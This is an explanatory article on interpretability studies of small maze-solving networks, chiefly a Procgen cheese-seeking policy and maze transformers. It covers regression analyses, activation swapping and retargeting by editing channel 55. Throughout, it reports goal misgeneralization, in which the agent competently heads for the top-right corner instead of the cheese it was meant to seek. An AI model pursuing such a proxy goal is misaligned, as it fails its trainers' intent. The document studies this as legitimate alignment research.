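# Goal and route representations in maze-solving networks

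## What are these maze-solving networks, and what do researchers look for inside them?

Maze-solving networks are neural networks that learn from many example mazes how to get from a starting square to a target. Those in the main studies are small by current standards, with between about one million and twenty million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They have little practical use, since an ordinary search algorithm always finds the shortest path. Researchers study them because it is easy to check everything that matters in a maze, namely where the target is, which neighbouring squares connect, and which path is shortest. Researchers can therefore test whether anything inside the network corresponds to these facts.

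Solving mazes doesn't show that a network represents the goal's location or plans a route. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the cheese in any maze without loops, and needs no map, planned route or knowledge of where the cheese is. If a network always took the shortest path, we could rule out wall-following, but many other methods would remain possible. So researchers record the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), look for patterns in them, and change them to see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

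Most of this work is on two kinds of network. The first is a reinforcement-learning policy that takes a picture of a maze and steers a mouse through it towards a piece of cheese. The second is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which takes a maze as text and outputs a path.

### The cheese policies

The pictures come from Procgen, a set of arcade-like video games that generate their levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In the maze game, the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and the cheese lies at a random spot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed only the cheese's position, putting it in the upper right corner of every training maze. After training, they placed the cheese at random again. The mouse still navigated the maze competently, but it ignored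 the cheese and went to the upper right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Evan Hubinger with the idea for such a test.

This is goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the trainers meant to instil. Langosco and colleagues set it against a failure of capability, where the agent does nothing sensible at all in the new situation. Their formal definition weighs two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run through the environment. On the "agent" explanation, something is pursuing a reward function $R$. On the "device" explanation, a fixed rule $d$ is producing moves that aim at nothing. Each explanation averages over its candidates with prior weights $\eta$:

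$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and yet $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs. On hand-built trajectories in a 20 by 20 grid, the definition separates the cases as hoped. The probability that a path came from an agent is 0.9999 for paths that head straight for the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wander at random until they hit a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

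The definition refers only to behaviour, so it applies equally to a network with an internal marker for "corner" and to one without. Behavioural tests can also distinguish only between goals that researchers thought to test. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the coin in training was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent might have been pursuing the coin, the wall or simply the right-hand side. Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases the agent passed through it and kept going right, which rules out the wall as the goal. They acknowledge that a goal they had not considered might also fit the behaviour in their experiments.

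The networks whose internals researchers later studied come from a graded version of the corner experiment. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) count fifteen of them, numbered 1 to 15, although the plot that Langosco and colleagues published runs to 16. Network *n* was trained on mazes with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. Most later studies examine the network with *n* = 5, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

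The networks were all trained the same way, except for the position of the cheese. Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that runs the current policy, compares the reward with a learned estimate, and shifts the policy in small steps towards moves that did better than the estimate. Each network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. Reward was discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese at the end of a 100-step walk was still worth about 9 points, and the pressure to take short routes was fairly mild. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rebuilt a related version of the environment, in which mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and unsuccessful episodes ended after 500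 steps.

Each of the fifteen is a policy network, meaning that it takes an observation, here a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze, and outputs a probability for each possible action. The five actions are the four moves and doing nothing. (The last layer has fifteen outputs because Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for all their games. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, add up seven of them to get the probability of doing nothing.) Each network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It has no memory, so it must recompute everything it uses about the maze, including any planned route, from each new image.

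A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. About halfway through, the cheese policies have 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, an activation near the top left of a channel depends mostly on the top left of the image, so a person can lay the channel over the maze and read it like a blurred picture. The match is approximate because the maze is 25 by 25 squares, so each activation covers about a square and a half in each direction.

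### Mazes as text

The material for the transformers comes from a software library, maze-dataset, which Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, introduced. It generates mazes on a grid, finds the shortest path between two random cells, and turns the result into a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model takes in and puts out. Every sequence has four parts: a list of connections (open passages between two adjacent cells), the origin, the target and the path. For a maze of two by two cells it might run like this:

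```
connections   (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ;  (1,0) ↔ (0,0) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ;
origin        (1,0)
target        (1,1)
path          (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1)
```

Each coordinate pair is a single token that gives the row and column, counting from zero at the top left. In the actual sequence, special marker tokens open and close each part, replacing the labels on the left. The origin is the bottom-left cell and the target is the bottom-right cell. They are neighbours, but the list contains no connection between them, so there is a wall, and the path has to go up, across and down again. A missing connection is the only sign of a wall in the text.

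In this format, the library shuffles the connections, so adjoining passages can be far apart in the list. Each cell also has its own token, so the tokens for (0,0) and (0,1) don't show that those cells are close together. A cheese policy, by contrast, receives an image that already shows the maze's layout. If a transformer has such a layout inside it, training must have produced it.

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) and *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) study transformers with 1.2 million to about 19 million parameters, trained on sequences of this kind. The models learn to predict the next token, without any reward. To test a model, researchers give it everything up to the marker that opens the path, then repeatedly take its most probable next token until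 the closing marker appears. Nothing prevents the model from writing a path that passes through a wall. The prompt includes the target, which the library picks at random, so no fixed place such as a corner can serve as a proxy for it. These models are therefore poorly suited to studying goal misgeneralization, and researchers have mainly used them to look for maps and routes. Both studies represent each cell as one token. According to its documentation, maze-dataset now offers 5.9 million ways to write a maze as tokens, so it is an open question how far the results depend on the one they used.

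A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with high weight. If a model combines its list of connections into a map, attention heads have to move the information about those connections between tokens.

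### Target, map and route

Researchers have looked for three things in these networks, and finding one does not establish whether the others are present. The target's position is the simplest. In a cheese policy, it would be represented by a group of activations that change when the cheese moves. A transformer already has the position in its prompt, so researchers check whether that information reaches the token at which the model picks its next step.

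A map is an internal representation of which cells are connected. The papers call it a world model, and Spies and colleagues adopt a definition that requires it both to preserve the structure of the environment and to affect what the model does. An agent with a target but no map could still head in roughly the right direction, though it would keep hitting dead ends.

A route representation is information about moves beyond the next one that the network holds before the agent makes them. Even an agent with a good map and a known target doesn't necessarily need one. If its network computed the distance from every square to the target, the agent could follow the shortest path by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the lowest distance, without storing a list of moves.

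### Seeing, decoding and editing

The evidence that a network "represents" one of these things varies widely in strength. The weakest kind is a pattern spotted by eye. Grietzer found channel 55, which became the most useful one to his team, by flicking through the channels of the *n* = 5 network on a display that updated as the team edited the maze. The channel had positive values where the cheese was. This is a good way to get ideas, but with 128 channels to look through, one might seem to follow the cheese by chance, and even a pattern that does follow it may be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses.

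Decoding a fact with a probe gives better evidence. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. In their study of structured representations, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a separate probe for each possible wall at each layer. Each probe is a vector $p$ with the same dimension as the residual-stream vector $R$, and it predicts a wall when $R \cdot p > 0.5$. If a probe does well on new mazes, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network itself may not extract it. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations along probe directions failed.

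A probe can also detect only what researchers train it to detect, so Spies and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation vector using a few active features out of many, then reconstructs the vector from them. Theirs had four times as many features as each vector had numbers. Researchers don't specify in advance what the features should represent. They check afterwards which ones are active when, for example, a particular maze connection is present. On its own, this is correlational evidence, like a probe's result.

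The strongest evidence is an edit that changes behaviour in the way the researchers predicted. In resampling, for example, researchers run the network on maze A, replace some of its activations partway through with those the same network computes on maze B, and let the run finish. This can test, in two ways, the hypothesis that certain channels carry only the position of the cheese. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, swapping those channels' activations should make no difference, however much the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in B, the mouse in A should behave as though the cheese were there.

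Researchers also set single activations by hand, switch the features of a sparse autoencoder on or off, or use a steering vector. A steering vector is the difference between the activations from two inputs, such as the same maze with and without cheese, and researchers add it to or subtract it from later activations. If an edit makes the agent head for a place the experimenter chose, without retraining, the experimenter has retargeted the agent.

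A change in behaviour alone is not enough for any of this. When Turner and colleagues added random numbers of about the same size as one of their steering vectors, the policy became somewhat incoherent, as one would expect from almost any damage. A failed edit proves less than a successful one, because the network may spread a fact over several directions, so that pushing along the single direction a probe has found disturbs something else as well. Spies and colleagues think this is why edits based on linear probes had failed in one type of transformer.

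## When does the cheese-trained network go to the cheese, and when to the corner?

The *n* = 5 network goes to the cheese in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others, and in a few it reaches neither. Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze predict the outcome. If they do, the outcome isn't random, and the predictive features are clues to what the network computes.

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse would reach it whichever of the two it was heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked only at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. (The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares.) They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region,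 where the cheese is probably only a few steps from the corner. That left 5,239 runs. Always guessing that the mouse goes to the cheese would be right for 71.4% of them.

### Three distances

They tried eleven features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square. They measured each pair both along the corridors (path distance) and straight through the walls (straight-line distance). The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the grid. Six of the eleven beat 71.4% on their own, and Mini and colleagues settled on three of those six. They combined the three by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

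$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.355 - 1.405\,c - 0.577\,p - 0.516\,s$$

Here $c$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and $p$ and $s$ are the path distance and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The regression was fitted on 80% of the runs and tested on the other 20%, and it was right 82.4% of the time, averaged over ten random splits. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is more likely to reach cheese that is close to the corner and close to the decision square.

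The distances are presumably in standard deviations, since a coefficient of −1.4 per maze square would mean the mouse almost never reached cheese even a few squares from the corner. If so, the mouse has about a 79% chance of reaching the cheese at average distances, and moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers this to 49%.

Mini and colleagues also left out each feature in turn to see how much accuracy fell:

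| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| $c$: cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| $p$: decision square to cheese, path | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| $s$: decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In the forum post where Mini and colleagues first described the network, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in another.

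Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the team, plotted the success rate against the cheese's offset from the corner and found a clear but nonlinear relationship. He cautioned that the plot was not direct evidence of causality. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so $c$ partly measures maze size.

### Correlated features and the discarded fourth factor

The other two features are harder to interpret because they nearly duplicate each other. Cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between $p$ and $s$ is 0.886. When two features rise and fall together, the data contain little information about their separate effects. Coefficients of −0.6 and −0.5 may fit about as well as −1.1 and 0, so a slightly different sample of mazes can change which pair fits better, and an estimated coefficient can even have the wrong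 sign.

Dan Braun raised this problem in a comment on the first post. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) responded with a fuller analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They computed each feature's variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of that feature's variation that the other features predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. The factor was 1.05 for $c$, 4.64 for $p$ and 4.66 for $s$.

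They then refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, with all six of the individually useful features included, to see which coefficients kept their signs. Only those of $c$, $p$ and $s$ did. (The coefficient of $s$ in this regression is +0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in the post. The minus sign must be right if the sign never changed.) In 200 further regressions on random subsets of features, $p$ and $s$ again kept their signs. The paper reports the same for $c$, while the post mentions a few flips. Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that the procedure is not rigorous, and say a statistician told them that no rigorous method would be quick to apply here.

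Their first post had used a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. That regression was right 83.3% of the time, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when it was further from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, since a decision far from the corner is less like anything in training. On its own, the feature had the expected negative sign but predicted slightly worse than the baseline, at 70.8%. Grietzer and Turner concluded that it was a statistical artifact and dropped it.

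This may have been premature. A commenter on the first post suggested that the sign is positive simply because a longer walk to the corner makes the corner less attractive, just as a longer walk to the cheese makes the cheese less attractive. Another of Grietzer and Turner's regressions fits this explanation. When they added the path distance from the cheese to the corner to the three main features, accuracy rose to 84.1% and the new feature had a coefficient of +1.099. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square, so its length is $p$ plus the distance from the decision square to the corner. Since $p$ was already in the regression, the new feature could add only this second distance, and its positive coefficient means that the network tended to go to the cheese more often when the walk to the corner was longer.

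Grietzer and Turner distrusted this feature because its sign was negative when used alone but positive when used with other features. Some change of sign is expected, though, because on its own the feature also includes the walk to the cheese. The feature adds 1.7 points of accuracy, more than either $p$ or $s$ adds in the table above. This doesn't prove that the network responds to the length of the walk to the corner, but an agent that discounts distant rewards would, so leaving that length out makes this explanation harder to test.

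### Does straight-line closeness matter?

Training discounted the reward for each step taken, and the network can see the walls, so an agent that cared only about reward should ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese through a wall. Before the project began, Turner expected this distance to have an effect even after accounting for path distance, and so proposed testing for it. Mini and colleagues conclude that it does have an effect, and that being visually close to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

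The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out $s$ lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. Leaving out $p$ lowers it by only 0.5 points, but leaving out both lowers it by about 5 points, to the 77.3% that $c$ achieves alone. So closeness to the cheese matters, but the regression gives little evidence about which measure of closeness matters.

The evidence for path distance is better, because Grietzer and Turner could edit mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept all straight-line distances the same, the network became reliably less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. Measuring this first step also avoids a flaw in the regression, whose outcome is whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese. The network samples its moves from its action probabilities, so a longer path gives the mouse more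 chances to stray even if it set out for the cheese. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make, and Grietzer and Turner describe their results from these edits as mixed and limited.

The effect also failed to replicate cleanly. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner lost no accuracy by dropping $s$, which surprised them because their other qualitative results did reproduce. They still "weakly believe" that the influence is real, but Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. The later paper still presents it as a finding in the main text, puts the caveats in an appendix, and says only that the conclusions held on the second dataset.

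Results from the other networks support it only inconsistently. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression for networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. They left out networks 1 and 2, which never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The table gives the coefficients to two decimal places.

| Network | $c$ | $p$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.94 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.44 | −0.28 | −0.48 |
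| 5 | −1.28 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| 6 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −0.32 |
| 7 | −1.67 | −1.09 | −0.21 |
| 8 | −1.83 | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −1.94 | −0.93 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −2.08 | −1.05 | −0.04 |
| 11 | −1.21 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 12 | −1.73 | −0.86 | 0 |
| 13 | −2.29 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 14 | −1.39 | −0.74 | +0.15 |
| 15 | −1.73 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

The coefficients of $p$ and $c$ are negative in all thirteen networks. The coefficient of $s$ is exactly zero in three, close to zero in two more, and positive in one. The exact zeros are partly a product of the method. Mini and colleagues used a regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, and when two variables are near-duplicates, it tends to keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero. So a zero doesn't show that the network ignores straight-line distance, but it isn't evidence that the network uses it either. The split of weight between $s$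 and $p$ is also unstable. In the *n* = 5 row, $s$ has about twice the weight of $p$, whereas in the larger sample $p$ has slightly more.

### Several goals or one?

Mini and colleagues read these results as evidence that the network has several goals, each active in some contexts. This is what one would expect from shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained agents come to have goals. Turner is one of its proponents. According to the theory, training produces many partial goals, or "shards", each most active in situations like those in which it earned reward. In training, the mouse earned reward by moving towards cheese that was close to both the mouse and the corner. A cheese shard should therefore weaken as the cheese gets further from the mouse or the corner, and a corner shard should then take over.

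The fact that distances predict the outcome isn't enough to support this, since an agent with fixed preferences would be predictable too. Suppose the agent assigns a value $V_c$ to the cheese and $V_k$ to the corner, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step. It will take the cheese when

$$V_c\,\gamma^{p} > V_k\,\gamma^{q},$$

where $q$ is the path distance from the decision square to the corner. Only $p$ and $q$ matter to such an agent. Grietzer and Turner argue that any effect of straight-line distance rules it out, and they lean partly on $s$. The much stronger effect of $c$ makes the case better. In the regression that included the path from the cheese to the corner, and therefore took account of both $p$ and $q$, the coefficient of $c$ was still −2.181. The network seems to give cheese less weight when it is far from the corner, however short the walk.

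A more complicated set of fixed preferences might still explain the behaviour. Grietzer and Turner sketch one in which the agent gains value on every turn for being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubt that it would predict the behaviour well, but they hadn't tested it. They also concede that an odd-looking utility function (a single fixed ranking of outcomes) could describe the same behaviour, and that the shard description might just be shorter. The disagreement is then partly about which description is more convenient.

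It would matter more if the network's priorities changed as the mouse moved through a single maze, and Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that they do. Statistics from decision squares can't show whether this happens, because they cover only one square per maze. Plots of the network's action probabilities at every square are more informative, and in one of them the mouse heads for the corner from three squares above the cheese.

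"Cheese" and "corner" may also be too simple a list of goals. Mini and colleagues at first treated mazes where the mouse reached neither as exceptions, but later called this a mistake. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) provides some evidence from inside the network for a pull towards the corner. It describes channels near the output that often point to the top right when the cheese is outside the training region.

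Another objection is that the network is too weak to tell us much about more capable agents. A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post predicted that, as agents improve, "it is trying to get the cheese" will become both the simpler and the more accurate description. Turner replied that this network is easily strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to reach it. Mini had also retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour.

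The commenter had in mind a different kind of agent, such as one trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The commenter offered even odds that such an agent would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and Turner said he would be somewhat surprised if it did. They disagreed less about the training data. The commenter suggested scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares across the maze, and Turner thought this had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

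### What does training select for?

Turner drew a broader conclusion in a comment under the first post by Mini and colleagues. He argued that the results refute the most confident versions of a common view of reinforcement learning. On this view, training selects whichever policies earn the most reward, and the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) only decide between policies that earn the same reward. This fits the case of *n* = 1, where the cheese is always in the corner square, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward and training could produce either. With *n* = 5, "go to the cheese" earns more, because the cheese could be on any free square in the corner region and a mouse that goes to the region and stops there will usually miss it. If training selected for reward first, Turner argued, it should have produced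 a network that always goes to the cheese, but it did not.

Another commenter asked whether anyone believes that reward always comes first and inductive biases only break ties. If that were true, the commenter argued, training would almost always select a network that had memorized its training data, and they had never seen anyone predict that. The commenter thought that inductive biases obviously do more than break ties, and that Turner had refuted a view that no one held.

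His argument has a further problem, even against the strong view. "Go to the corner region" fails to maximize reward when *n* = 5, but "go towards the corner, then to any cheese nearby" does not. In training the cheese was always close to the corner, and Grietzer and Turner note that the decision square was almost always inside the 5 by 5 region. A mouse following the combined policy would therefore reach the cheese with hardly any wasted steps and earn almost the same reward as a pure cheese-seeker. The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is far from the corner, which never happened in training. So the network's behaviour is compatible with the view that training selects for reward and that inductive biases determine which of the equally rewarded policies is learned. It is evidence against the assumption that the learned policy must have a single goal that can be stated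 in a few words.

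## Where does the network hold the cheese's position, and can editing it redirect the agent?

Moving the cheese changes what the *n* = 5 network does, so information about the cheese's position must get from the image to the output. Mini and colleagues looked for it about halfway through the network, after the eighth of the fifteen convolutional layers. The later layers receive only the 32,768 activations of this layer's 128 channels, so any information they use about the cheese must be in those activations.

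Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the image, because convolutions pass information only between nearby positions and no layer combines the whole image until just before the output. Mini and colleagues calculated that cheese pixels in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in each channel at this layer, and cheese pixels in the middle only 100. In a large maze, an activation near the cheese therefore can't depend on the walls at the far end. The network may already have the cheese's position at this layer, but it can't yet have computed a long route there.

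### Eleven channels picked out by eye

The first channel Peli Grietzer found was channel 55, one of those whose activations changed when the team removed the cheese from a maze. Its activations are usually around +0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive patch moves left when the cheese does. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the network's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other change in its behaviour.

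Such a small effect suggests that the network doesn't depend on channel 55 alone. Grietzer and Alex Turner looked through all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven "cheese-tracking channels", whose high values follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They had no numerical criterion, so someone else might have chosen a slightly different set. Someone looking for bright patches could also easily miss a channel with unusually low values at the cheese, or a position that shows up only in the combined values of several channels.

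Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant because eleven channels carry roughly the same information. But the later layers don't seem to treat them all alike. Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found evidence that the network uses channels 42 and 55 very differently. One team member suggested in a comment under their forum post that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. It is unclear how common such channels are in other agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up, found no comparable specialization.

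### Swapping in activations from another maze

A bright patch at the cheese doesn't show what the later layers do with it. Mini and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis that the eleven channels affect the agent's moves only through the cheese's position in the image, and that the network gets everything else it uses from the other 117 channels.

They tested it by resampling, following causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. They replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second, randomly generated maze (the donor), which had its cheese at the same coordinates but unrelated walls. For comparison, they also used donors with the cheese somewhere else.

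The first test measured whether the swap changed the network's most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed this action 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The gap between these numbers is good evidence that the channels influence the mouse largely through the cheese's position. If they influenced it only that way, the second number would be zero, because the swap leaves the information about the cheese's position unchanged. Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also have a weak influence through something else.

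The 40% is harder to interpret. We shouldn't expect 100%, because the new cheese position may lie down the same branch as the old one, and because the network often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. Mini and colleagues don't report how often the most probable action changes when the real cheese is moved to the new position, which would be a natural comparison. If that figure were also about 40%, the eleven channels might carry nearly all the information about the cheese that the network uses at this layer, whereas 80% would mean they were missing a lot.

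Their pictures of individual mazes suggest that the network treats the swapped-in position much like real cheese. When the donor maze had its cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to the corresponding place. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually ignored it and headed for the top right, as it often does when real cheese is in the bottom right.

### A weaker result across whole mazes

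In the second test, Mini and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the action probabilities at every free square of 30 mazes, then averaged the changes. They repeated the procedure with eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117.

| Channels swapped | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

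As the hypothesis predicts, the cheese's position matters for the cheese-tracking channels but makes little difference for the random ones. The changes in action probabilities are all small, partly because most squares are in corridors, where there is only one sensible way to go wherever the cheese is. In one maze that the team illustrated, swapping just four of the channels turned the mouse away from the real cheese and towards the donor's, even though it changed the action probabilities by only 1.0% on average.

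Turner still found the result somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. Swapping the cheese-tracking channels should do nothing when the cheese is in the same place, but it changed behaviour by 0.88%. That is more than swapping random channels did, and about 70% as much as swapping in a random cheese position.

The first of the team's two explanations is that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action probabilities, so any disturbance to them has a large effect. They checked this by swapping a randomly chosen channel, channel 52, which changed the probabilities by 0.06% whether or not the cheese matched. Swapping channel 55 changed them by 0.18% when the cheese matched and 0.31% when it didn't. This supports the explanation, but only weakly, because the team tested just one random channel.

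This explains why the figure is higher for the cheese-tracking channels than for the random ones, but the strict hypothesis still fails. Swapping a channel can't have an effect if its usable information stays the same, however influential the channel is. The later layers must be using other information from the eleven channels, such as information about the walls around the cheese.

The second explanation is that the average is a poor statistic, because it treats many tiny changes in unimportant squares the same as one large change at a fork. A commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there if it followed the policy for a long time, which one can compute from the action probabilities. The team doesn't seem to have tried this, but the decision-square test handles the same problem more simply by including only the squares where the mouse chooses between cheese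 and corner. This is probably why its result is so much clearer.

### Retargeting with a single activation

Turner guessed that if he moved the positive values in channel 55, the mouse would follow. The edit he tried is very simple:

1. Choose a target square and find the matching position in channel 55 by scaling the 25 by 25 maze down to the 16 by 16 grid. A square 20 columns from the left, for example, corresponds to about the 13th column of the channel.
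2. Give the network the ordinary image of the maze and run it up to the layer with the eleven channels.
3. Replace the activation at the chosen position with +5.5, and leave the other 32,767 as they are.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and pick the mouse's move from the resulting probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after every move.

In many mazes, the mouse goes to the region around the target and ignores the real cheese, even though the image and the network's weights are unchanged. Mini and colleagues stress that this retargeting requires changing only one of 32,768 activations.

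The edit is stronger than that ratio suggests, because the new value is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. The team tried a range of values and tuned the choice by hand on one maze, because larger values worked better than natural ones. It is also unsurprising that one activation can be enough to specify a place, since each activation in a channel corresponds to a small patch of the maze.

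The edit could still easily have failed. The real cheese remains in the image, so channel 55 and the other ten channels keep their usual positive patches there. In training, all eleven always gave matching positions for the cheese, so conflicting positions might have disrupted the network and made the mouse wander. For example, the team pointed out that if the network used the cheese's position to infer where the top right was, inconsistent signals could have badly damaged its ability to navigate. Instead, the mouse usually kept moving competently, whether or not it went to the target.

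The team also tested whether channel 55's values away from the cheese matter. These values are mostly negative, with no obvious pattern. The next part of the network begins with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so they can't affect the computation there. They could still affect later layers, because the network adds the original activations back in afterwards. To test this, the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except at the target, which they set to a high positive value. Retargeting worked about as well as before, and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the cheese's own positive patch. So the channel seems to influence the mouse mostly through its positive values.

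The other channels vary in how useful they are for redirecting the mouse. Editing channel 88 has almost the same effect as editing channel 55. Editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner, and the team couldn't say when it would steer the mouse strongly.

Mini and colleagues also edited several channels at once, setting the target position to +1.0 in all eleven, or to +2.3 in seven they call the effective channels (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113). To compare these edits, they needed to measure how strongly the network steers the agent toward a given square.

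### Normalized path probability

Only one shortest path leads from the start to any given target square. Suppose it takes $t$ steps, and let $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_t$ be the probabilities that the policy gives to the right move at each step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target without a single wrong move. This chance shrinks quickly as paths get longer, so Mini and colleagues take the $t$-th root of the product and call the result the normalized path probability:

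$$P_{\text{path}} = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_t)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. If a three-step path has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216, and the cube root of that is 0.6. A path of any length would also score 0.6 if every step had a probability of 0.6.

In each of the first 100 mazes, the team aimed the edit at every reachable square in turn and computed a score for each one. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

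These per-step figures are not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the chance of a ten-step walk with no wrong move would be $0.695^{10}$, or about 2.6%. At 0.647 per step, it would be about 1.3%. Mini and colleagues describe the improvement from editing all eleven channels as slight, but it doubles the chance of going straight to the target on a ten-step walk and quadruples it on a twenty-step walk.

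The score doesn't determine how often the mouse arrives, either. A mouse that takes the correct step 65% of the time and otherwise stands still scores 0.65 and always gets there eventually. Another mouse might take the correct step 95% of the time on nine of its ten moves, but only 2% of the time at the one fork. It also scores about 0.65, but it will nearly always go the wrong way. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the forum post announcing these results, calls the score a rough measure of how likely the policy is to visit a part of the maze. Measuring how often retargeting succeeds would require running the edited policy many times and counting arrivals.

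The averages for the edited networks, 0.647 and 0.695, are hard to judge without the average for the unedited one. They include squares that the mouse would pass anyway on its way to the corner, and these get high scores even without an edit. Mini and colleagues show the unedited network's scores only as a heatmap, on which the route to the top right stands out, and give no average in the text. The heatmaps show that the edits increase the scores, but without that average we can't calculate the average increase.

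Second, the team removed the cheese from the mazes before measuring the edits, to reduce variance. The average scores therefore measure how well an edit attracts the mouse when no cheese competes with it. They don't measure how often the mouse leaves real cheese behind to go to the edited location, as it does in the most striking demonstrations.

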